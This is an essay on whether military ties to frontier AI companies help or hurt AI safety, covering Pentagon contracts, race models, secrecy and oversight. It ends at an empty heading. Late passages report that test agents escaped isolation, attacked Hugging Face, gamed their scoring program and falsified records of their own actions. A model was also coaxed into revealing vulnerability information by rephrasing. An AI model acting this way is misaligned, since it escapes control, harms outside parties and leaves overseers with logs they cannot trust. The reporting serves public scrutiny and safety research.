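# Military and State Ties in AI: What the Military-Industrial Complex Idea Implies for AI Safety

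## What is the military-industrial complex, and do AI companies belong to it?

The military-industrial complex is a country's armed forces, their suppliers and the politicians who fund them, seen as a group whose shared interests can distort public policy. US President Dwight D. Eisenhower made the phrase famous in 1961, when the suppliers built bombers and missiles. More recently, writers have applied it to frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the summer of 2025, all four signed agreements with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War).

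Critics argue that military and state ties make advanced AI less safe because rivals rush, secrecy grows and the public loses control over decisions. Defenders answer that only states can provide security, get competitors to coordinate and exercise legitimate control. Part of the dispute is about whether AI companies depend on the military as arms makers do. Sixty years of experience with arms makers is a fair guide to how AI companies will behave if they do, but it may mislead if they depend on the military in some other way or hardly at all.

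### Eisenhower's two warnings

Eisenhower, a former general, gave his farewell address on television three days before he left office. The transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)* contains two warnings, and the first is much better known.

Until the Second World War, Eisenhower said, the United States had no armaments industry; civilian manufacturers made weapons when a war required them. By 1961 it had a permanent one. Three and a half million people worked directly in the defence establishment, and the country spent more each year on military security than the net income of all its corporations. Eisenhower thought this necessary, but he worried about "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", over government by the military and the arms industry together. Unsought influence can grow without a conspiracy, out of jobs and budgets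 that nobody designed to produce it.

Eisenhower's second warning was about research. Science had become so expensive that the federal government paid for a growing share of it, and he feared that the money would come to dominate scholars. He also feared the reverse, that a "scientific-technological elite" might capture public policy. Officials who cannot judge a technology themselves have to ask the people who build it. His remedy for the misuse of military and industrial power was an "alert and knowledgeable citizenry", which requires that citizens can find out what is going on.

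In *Profits of War*, Hartung and Semler describe the complex as the uniformed military and the arms industry promoting spending that serves their budgets and profits, often regardless of what the country's security requires. The military generally wants more capability than its rivals have, and suppliers, who want contracts, stress the threats that their products would meet. Legislators add their support because they want jobs for their districts and funds for their campaigns, so a weapon with factories in many districts gains many defenders. Classification, the legal restriction of information to people with a government security clearance, stops outsiders from checking whether the threat is real or the weapon works. Everyone involved may be sincere, but none of them has much reason to argue for buying less.

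The presence of all these parts doesn't prove that they distort decisions, though. Countries need weapons, and a supplier's advice is sometimes right. To show *unwarranted* influence, a critic has to identify a decision that would have been different if made on its merits, which is hard when the relevant documents are secret.

### Two meanings of "safety"

Writers on this subject use the word "safety" in two ways. AI safety means preventing serious harm caused by AI accidents, misuse or loss of human control, and much of it concerns models more capable than today's. Safety engineering is an older discipline, used for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Engineers specify what a system must do, test it under realistic conditions and have someone independent check the results before anyone relies on it.

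Most critics of military AI use "safety" in the engineering sense. Gonzalez, for example, argues that venture capital pushes defence start-ups from prototype to production before adequate testing, which endangers soldiers and civilians. A system can be safe in one sense but not the other. A targeting system might pass every engineering test and still add to a race towards AI that nobody can control. A model with no dangerous goals might also be poor at telling a lorry from a rocket launcher.

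### What the companies signed

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic described its award as a two-year agreement to build prototypes. The awards are "other transaction" agreements, a type of federal contract exempt from the standard procurement rules.

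The public learned little about the terms until September 2026, when The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The article was based on more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that the outlet had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses ranging from "warfighting" and intelligence to logistics. The Pentagon could brief the companies on missions, threats and its plans for AI, and the companies would comment on those plans and brief the Pentagon on where their technology was heading. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as games. A February 2026 amendment added that OpenAI would place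 engineers with military units, including combatant commands.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models, on the reasoning that they see new developments first. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest. Khlaaf wants independent assessment, and says the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured "speculative 'existential' risks" that make their products look impressive. That criticism applies to much of what other people call AI safety. The objection to self-assessment seems right whatever one thinks of existential risk. But the Pentagon's reasoning has some merit too, because nobody outside a company can test a model it hasn't released, and The Intercept reported no case in which officials used a company's forecast in place of their own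 tests.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks. Accounts of the number of companies differ because the morning's press release listed seven (Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) and the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The final version of the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists all eight and permits "lawful operational use", but does not state what the agreements are worth. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still settling details, and the outlet could not establish how much, "if anything", the Pentagon was paying. Anthropic was not on the list, after a dispute over limits on military use.

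Congress knew little more about the contracts. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in July that the department had disclosed nothing of substance about them beyond the "lawful operational use" standard. She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, a company that had not yet publicly released a model. The secrecy in Eisenhower's account is plainly present here.

### How much money is involved

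If OpenAI and Anthropic each received the full $200 million over two years, together they would take in $200 million a year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the two companies' combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year) at $100 billion by July 2026. The contracts could supply at most about 0.2 percent of that revenue.

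Even that is generous, because it counts the ceiling, which is the most the government could pay, rather than the amount committed. The War Department's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's agreement at $200 million, of which the department committed only $1,999,998 at signing. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a procurement database, shows that by the end of March 2026 the agreement had been extended by a year to June 2027 and its recorded value had risen by one dollar. HigherGov's entry for Anthropic, *HQ08832590014*, also gave about $2 million as of August 2025.

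The undisclosed agreements of May 2026 could make military work a significant share of revenue, but only if they are very large. Military work would need to bring in $5 billion a year to reach 5 percent of that combined revenue. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted $5.8 billion in Pentagon money earmarked for nine AI firms combined in the last fiscal year.

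Arms makers can earn far more from defence contracts than the four frontier AI companies. Lockheed Martin had $76 billion in defence contracts in fiscal 2025, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a report by Toh and Ayoub (2026) for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. That $76 billion is 190 times what the four companies could receive in a year if the Pentagon spent up to their 2025 contract ceilings. Google is a partial exception because it shares a cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

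The companies also don't price their government work as though they needed the income. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, announced a deal offering ChatGPT for $1 per agency, which it called the first of its kind (GSA, 2025). A year later OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) offered governments free licences and half-price usage. Software firms often give discounts to win customers, so these offers need not be a bid for political favour. But they do suggest that this year's licence fees are not the main thing the companies want from government.

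### Dependence without large contracts

AI companies may want the government's permission to release their models. In June 2026 the government placed an export control on Fable, a new Anthropic model. According to media reports cited by Fortune (2026), this happened after researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got information about software vulnerabilities out of the model by rephrasing a question and took the finding to the White House. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Fortune that OpenAI might now hesitate before its next release, for fear of losing billions to a similar order. President Trump has also asked companies to give the government 30 days to review new models before release, though this is voluntary.

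The sums at stake here are much larger than the contracts. During its legal fight over a supply-chain risk designation, a government finding that excludes a supplier from defence work, Anthropic said that official retaliation could cost it billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. A company in litigation has reason to estimate its losses high. Its later share prospectus warned investors that government attitudes could damage its relations with customers, though companies routinely include warnings about policy, as the Deccan Chronicle noted in *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Still, losses on that scale are plausible, because a hostile government can frighten off private customers, who provide most of the revenue.

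Public authorities also have influence over AI companies through their energy needs. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported that Anthropic had $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Data centres on that scale need power connections and building permits. But civilian bodies grant most of those, and there is little evidence that military work has made them easier to get.

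Companies also influence the state, and procurement rules are the clearest example. The Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* describes a defence bill, broadly supported by the defence industry, that would cut back cost disclosures and testing requirements. Supporters say the old rules are slow and keep new suppliers out. That may well be true, but the changes would also leave officials with less evidence about whether a product works, which is safety in the engineering sense. Other transaction agreements grew from about 1,700 awards in 2019 to 7,400 in 2024, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many it had.

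Lobbying has grown from a low base. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found that the nine firms it examined raised their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. Lockheed Martin alone spent $11.7 million on lobbying in 2025.

### The case for a "military-AI complex"

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued for the label in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* (2024), before most of this happened. The Biden administration had just issued a national security memorandum telling agencies to help American AI companies obtain talent and computing resources and to adopt their models for defence. Frazier objected that only a handful of companies could afford to train such models, so faster procurement would entrench them and leave the government reliant on them. His example was Boeing, one of only three suppliers competing to launch national security satellites,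 whose troubles had forced Congress to consider what to do if it went bankrupt. He also saw a repeat of the nuclear build-up, in which the United States accumulated weapons first and sought restraint after the Cuban missile crisis. He proposed more competition, de-escalation with China, and military use of only thoroughly tested models, even if they are slightly less advanced.

Recent events partly contradict the claim about reliance. By June 2026, only months after falling out with Anthropic, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off the company's models, Fortune reported. It could not replace Boeing that quickly. But the list of eight suppliers overstates the competition, because several of them mainly provide chips or cloud computing, and only three (OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, through xAI) were among the four frontier companies of 2025.

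Toh and Ayoub offer more evidence of influence. Since 2016, defence revenue has grown by a median of 54 percent a year at Palantir, which sells data analysis software, and 143 percent a year at Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Both rates are higher than those of almost all other large contractors. Anduril has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans others in Ohio and Rhode Island, much as older contractors spread their plants across congressional districts. A former Anduril director is now under secretary of the Army and has promised to stay out of most matters that affect the company's finances. The Army Reserve has made four executives from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab lieutenant colonels, one from each company, to advise on AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts.

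Most of this evidence concerns Palantir and Anduril, which are defence contractors in the ordinary sense and clearly fit Eisenhower's description. The evidence on frontier companies is patchier and mostly about people and politics. For example, an OpenAI executive serves in the military, and an OpenAI cofounder is among the backers of a political fund that opposes candidates who want to slow AI down.

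### Where the comparison with arms makers fails

The Pentagon is the only American buyer of aircraft carriers, so it can dictate terms to whoever builds them. In Silicon Valley, it is "not even an important minority buyer", according to a former Pentagon procurement specialist quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It doesn't finance the product either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) estimates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion. A shipyard that turned down the Navy would close, but a frontier AI company can turn down a military contract and survive on its other customers, provided that the government doesn't go after those as well.

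Eisenhower's first warning fits these companies badly, at least for now. They don't need a large defence budget, and they have little reason to invent enemies to sell more models to the military. His second warning fits much better. It can apply without big contracts, as long as officials must rely on a few experts to tell them what a technology can do and how dangerous it is. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the government's commission on AI and national security while investing in AI start-ups, and by 2021 Congress had written more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law. The commission may have been right about all of them, but few people in Congress knew enough to judge.

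## Do military ties speed up an AI race, or help governments slow it?

Military ties could speed up AI development if defence officials fear a rival's lead more than an accident. They could also help slow it, because a government, unlike a company, can make every company in the country wait and can bargain with other governments. Weighing these effects requires understanding what makes a race dangerous.

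### How rivalry eats into precautions

Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to cut precautions because each fears that another will finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

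Every team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At enmity 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds safely, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by Δ. The follower can win only by undercutting the leader's safety level, *s*, by more than Δ, and its AI then works with probability just under *s* − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins, which the follower values at *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The follower gains nothing by undercutting if *s* − Δ is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the follower a reason to undercut it.

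The follower could erase a lead of 0.1 by giving up a tenth of full safety. With that lead and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose safety of at most 0.2 without losing, so the risk of disaster is 80 percent. The risk falls to 50 percent at enmity of 0.2 and to zero at 0.1. If the leader chose safety of 0.6 at enmity of 0.5, the follower could win with safety just under 0.5, and it would prefer that to the payoff of 0.3 it would get if the leader won.

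Military ties can change both the lead and the enmity in the model. Government help with chips, talent and security might lengthen a country's lead, while treating the other side as an enemy raises enmity. If the lead doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 but enmity rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the risk goes up from 50 to 60 percent. Nobody has measured either quantity for real companies or countries, so the model can show whether a change raises or lowers the risk, but not how large the risk is today. It also assumes a single finish line, which real AI development may not have.

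### What rivals know about each other

Critics of racing usually count secrecy among its harms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that secrecy would make a proper public debate about the risks harder. But Armstrong and colleagues found that, within the race itself, not knowing teams' capabilities can reduce the risk. For two teams at the highest enmity, with capabilities spread over a range twice as wide as the safety scale, their formulas give zero risk if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if everyone knows everything. Seeing a rival close behind forces a team to cut precautions to stay ahead, so a team that can't see its position has less reason to cut them.

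This is awkward for anyone who says that secrecy always makes races worse, but it doesn't vindicate military secrecy either. A classified project hides its capabilities from rivals while knowing its own, so the fair comparison is between private and public knowledge. Which of those is safer depends on enmity. If enmity is only 0.1 and capabilities vary over half the width of the safety scale, the same formulas give a 70 percent risk when capabilities are private and 19 percent when they are public. (Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams might really be ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. That was easier to believe in 2013 than it is now, when companies test every model on dozens of benchmarks.)

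They also conceded, in a footnote, that secrecy can get in the way of trust when teams need an agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible. Knowing that a rival is close can frighten a team that acts alone, but secrecy is most harmful where an agreement is possible, because teams that have agreed to go slowly need to know that neither is cheating.

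### The Pentagon's hurry

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, used the phrase "AI arms race" and the slogan "speed wins" in a January memorandum, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026). He told commanders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend, but Hegseth doesn't define the word, and elsewhere he complains about ideological "tuning" of models, so it isn't clear which risks he was prepared to accept. The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

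Seven "pace-setting projects" must report every month on how fast they deploy AI, but the unclassified text contains no comparable requirement to report errors. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation" in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". The sentence could mean that he wanted to remove obstacles to testing, but it ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation", which suggests that he saw testing as one of the obstacles.

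In May 2025 Hegseth had already ordered cuts to the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to oversee trials of weapons under realistic conditions and report on them independently. His order limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size. The official reason was to remove duplication and save money, so the order is poor evidence that fear of China drove the cuts. The armed services still run their own tests, but the cuts reduced safety in the engineering sense because fewer independent people were available to check AI systems when the order to field them faster came in the January memorandum.

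It is much less certain whether the memorandum also makes companies *build* more powerful AI faster. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) interprets it as a plan to win a race to adopt AI, in which the side that learns and fields fastest wins. Hegseth wants the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Because the 30 days start only when a company releases a model, the deadline puts more pressure on the military's own checks than on the company's. Companies also earn far more from commercial customers than from Pentagon contracts, and would be racing for those customers anyway.

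Talk of a race with China may do more to remove precautions than the contracts do. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. He told reporters "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and said he didn't want anything to get in the way of that lead, according to Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026). American technology companies, not just the armed forces, have made this argument. They were using competition with China to fend off regulation by 2018, years before the frontier companies signed their Pentagon agreements, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Some commanders are also more cautious than their civilian superiors. While a Pentagon official told reporters that AI should help troops find and strike targets faster,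 officials at US Special Operations Command described it as a way to give troops more time to focus.

### Two failures in 2026

Critics can point to two incidents from the war with Iran as signs that haste causes harm. In the first, a US missile hit a school in Minab in late February and killed an estimated 120 children. The military was using software to generate targets on a scale it had not tried before. The software produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets, according to a Washington Post account cited by Air Force Times.

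AI's role in the strike on the school is unknown. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence, which did not show that the site had become a school. A Los Angeles Times report, summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, said that somebody missed an analyst's note and that military computer systems did not share information. Both failures could have happened without AI, and better software might have brought the note to someone's attention. AI is alleged to have produced targets faster than people could check them. That would be a serious failure, but whether it happened here depends on whether a person verified this target and how long they had. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*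 (November 2026). Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) cites media reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude during the Iran operations, but that does not show that Claude was used to choose this target.

AI's part in the second incident is clearer, though the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report circulated that spring had wrongly placed nuclear weapons components on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. According to *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (Ornedo, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with secret signals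 intelligence and misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to write up the result. Armed troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and called the operation off.

All of this comes from four unnamed people. The Pentagon would not discuss it, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Accounts differ on the analyst's role. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an analyst at Special Operations Command produced the false report, whereas according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, an analyst there discovered that AI had produced it. Biddle's version fits the other accounts better.

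The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Biddle goes further and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, but that would have required China to respond with force and both sides to escalate to nuclear war. Boarding a Chinese ship on false grounds would have been dangerous even without that escalation. Biddle makes a better point when he contrasts the incident with the industry's fear of rogue AI, since the danger came from a person trusting a wrong answer rather than a machine escaping control. CNN's sources said that different parts of the government use different tools, with no common standard for verifying their output. If the sources are right, this is good evidence that the military adopted AI before it had learned to check it, but it is weak evidence on whether military customers are pushing companies towards more powerful models.

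### Is it an arms race at all?

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the phrase "AI arms race" misdescribes the competition. In an arms race, rivals increase their spending on weapons unusually fast in response to each other. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most of the investment comes from companies with civilian customers. Military spending on AI was too small a share of defence budgets to qualify as an arms race. The figures for 2026 partly support his argument. The $5.8 billion that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted for nine AI firms is less than 1 percent of the US defence budget, though that total excludes what the military services spend on AI through other suppliers.

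Calling AI competition an arms race affects policy. Countries can count missiles and agree to stop making them, but they can't sensibly agree to stop using AI, which hospitals and banks also use. Officials who believe they are in an arms race may also treat every Chinese advance in commercial AI as a military threat, which would increase enmity as the race model defines it.

Scharre still warned that the competition could be harmful, because countries might cut corners on testing if they *believed* they were racing. The January memorandum reads very much like what he feared. He also worries about fighting that moves too fast for people to stop. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he asked how anyone would end a war "happening at superhuman speeds" and said that nobody had a good answer. The Chinese ship is a mild example, since officials had time to check the report before anyone boarded.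 They would not have that time with systems built to act within seconds.

### Winning by enough to be careful

Some people who take the dangers of advanced AI seriously want the state much more involved. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to be capable of doing AI research by about 2027 and then to improve very quickly to far beyond human ability, giving whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage. He thought China could catch up by stealing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because companies' security could not keep out a determined state. So he expected, and wanted, the US government to lead a project that would tightly secure the research.

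His argument is partly about safety. If the United States is only two months ahead at the critical moment, it can't stop when a model behaves strangely without risking its lead. If it is two years ahead, it can use some of that time to make the next system safe. It could also offer China, which would then have little hope of winning, a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. Armstrong and colleagues likewise argue that a longer lead allows more precaution. They also found that merging teams usually lowers the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 paper by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, supports this with a model in which splitting an industry into more firms shifts its resources towards speed. A single national project would at least stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from racing one another.

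Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that Aschenbrenner's own assumptions count against the plan. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, and if governments understand this, then China couldn't let an American project near completion without responding. It would have strong reasons to speed up, steal the work, sabotage it or attack. The project would produce the close and hostile race it was supposed to prevent. The original Manhattan Project is not a reassuring precedent, because the United States began it for fear of a German bomb and continued it after learning, by late 1944, that Germany had no serious programme.

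Katzke and Futerman also dispute that the race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises of restraint are worthless. They think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather that nobody raced, and races only if it expects the other to. Inspections can then help by assuring each side that the other is not racing. Which dilemma applies depends on how dangerous leaders believe the technology is. A government that sees a 1 percent chance of disaster may well prefer winning to mutual restraint, but one that sees a 50 percent chance should not. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out.

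Even if a leader plans to use its lead for safety work, racing to get that lead can hold back safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that much of this research needs access to AI systems at the current level of capability, both to study and to help with the work. Racing shortens the time between one level and the next, so researchers get less done at each. A long pause near the end of the race could make up for some of this, but only if the leader can tell when the end is near and its government is willing to stop.

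Aschenbrenner seems right that a narrow lead is dangerous and that companies can't protect their weights from foreign intelligence services alone. But his proposed government project works only if the gain to the US lead outweighs the added hostility with China, and he gives little reason to expect that once China knows about the project. A government could improve security at the companies without announcing a race to superintelligence, which would provide some of the benefit with less risk.

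### Who could slow everyone down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement says that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally (text reproduced in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask for a pause, and they disagree about when to use such tools (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

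The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So one company can pause for a while after a breach, but not for long if its competitors carry on.

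Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their premises. The government could block dangerous training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause. Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem* reports that he has also called for a coalition of democracies to coordinate on chips, export controls and safety standards, so he wants restraint at home while keeping a lead over rivals abroad. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. Anthropic could probably afford compliance more easily than a small competitor,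 but the plan would delay its own models too.

There is a strong case for relying on states to slow an AI race. A company that slows down by itself loses customers, and an agreement among competitors to slow down together may break competition law. No company can inspect a Chinese data centre or punish a rival for cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check each other's compliance with missile limits, so military and intelligence agencies can help maintain an agreement as well as compete in a race. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its computers are training, so an AI treaty would also need inspections or monitoring of chips.

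None of this requires the Pentagon to be a customer of the companies. The power to block a training run comes from legislation, and the government showed with its export control on Anthropic's Fable model that it can already hold back a release. The Pentagon's deadline doesn't rule out a slower pace either. Amodei's waiting period would apply to a model's use inside the company, whereas Hegseth's 30 days begin at public release, so a government could in principle impose both. Trump's reason for calling off the May order is harder to reconcile with pacing, since he said nothing should get in the way of the lead over China. Yet in the same month, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*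 (2026). The dialogue doesn't commit either country to slowing down, but they could use it to discuss what each would need to see before doing so.

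## Do military ties weaken public oversight, or put AI under legitimate control?

If governments are to hold back AI models, someone must be able to check whether they use that power well. Critics say military ties make this harder because they bring military secrecy. Defenders reply that some secrecy is necessary, and that elected officials have a better claim to control a powerful technology than the companies that make it.

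### How secrecy could make AI less safe

The finding that secrecy can lower the risk of a race concerned what rivals know about each other, but oversight depends on what everyone else knows. When the military tests a model on a classified network, outside researchers can't repeat the test or see what the testers left out. If the model later fails, the people who know may be forbidden to warn a hospital that uses a similar one. Officials can tell critics that the classified evidence would change their minds, and the critics can't answer without seeing it. AI companies also keep their training methods confidential for commercial reasons, so even an official with a security clearance may not have all the relevant information.

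Closed hearings and inspectors general can make up for some of this. But they work only if the people asking questions know what to ask about, and Senator Warren's July letter suggests that Congress had learned very little about the AI contracts.

### A clause about refusals

AI models decline some requests, usually on safety grounds. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, a contract document the outlet obtained through its lawsuit required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates".

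The outlet had asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing in the papers marked this one as a draft. Another document showed that OpenAI had agreed on 6 February to a version with the same number. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the paper was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said the paper was not the final version. OpenAI said it had rejected the phrase and the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson said no active contract with OpenAI contained it. The version OpenAI signed on 27 February has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all its text.

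The public can't check OpenAI's denial, because the government redacted the passage that would confirm or refute it. The denial may well be true, since companies do negotiate clauses out of drafts and a false denial this specific would be risky.

The clause wouldn't necessarily have been dangerous, either. Khlaaf thought it probably meant "little or no safeguards", but it can be read more mildly. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of its prompts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, presumably because people who fight diseases have good reasons to ask about them. An analyst who tracks chemical weapons could run into similar refusals. The Pentagon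 may have wanted OpenAI to remove obstacles of this kind, or it may have wanted a model that would help with almost anything. The papers don't list the requests the Pentagon had in mind.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Outsiders learned far more about the July 2026 breach that forced OpenAI to pause its training. The breach had no reported connection to the company's military work. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI promised a public technical report after other AI executives demanded details, Fortune (2026) reported. In that report, released in August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed several signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

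OpenAI also let in outside investigators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, to OpenAI's offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and they seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. That finding is useful to any company that relies on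 such records to catch misbehaving agents.

The investigators had this access only because OpenAI granted it. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, excluded the agents' later intrusion into its own infrastructure and could redact anything that was not already public. METR says it flagged every redaction that mattered to its report's conclusions. It took no payment, but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

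Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI in September whether it had restricted what the investigators could see. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that no government agency had both the authority and the expertise to investigate, and called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to trace such behaviour back to the training that caused it, which could take months. In another project, outside access exposed several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system after one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks attacking it, METR reported.

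So a company can limit oversight without military involvement. But OpenAI was free to invite outsiders in, and Hugging Face to go to the police. If agents escaped on a classified network, OpenAI would legally need the government's permission to show the records to researchers without clearances or to publish the researchers' findings.

### What has to stay secret

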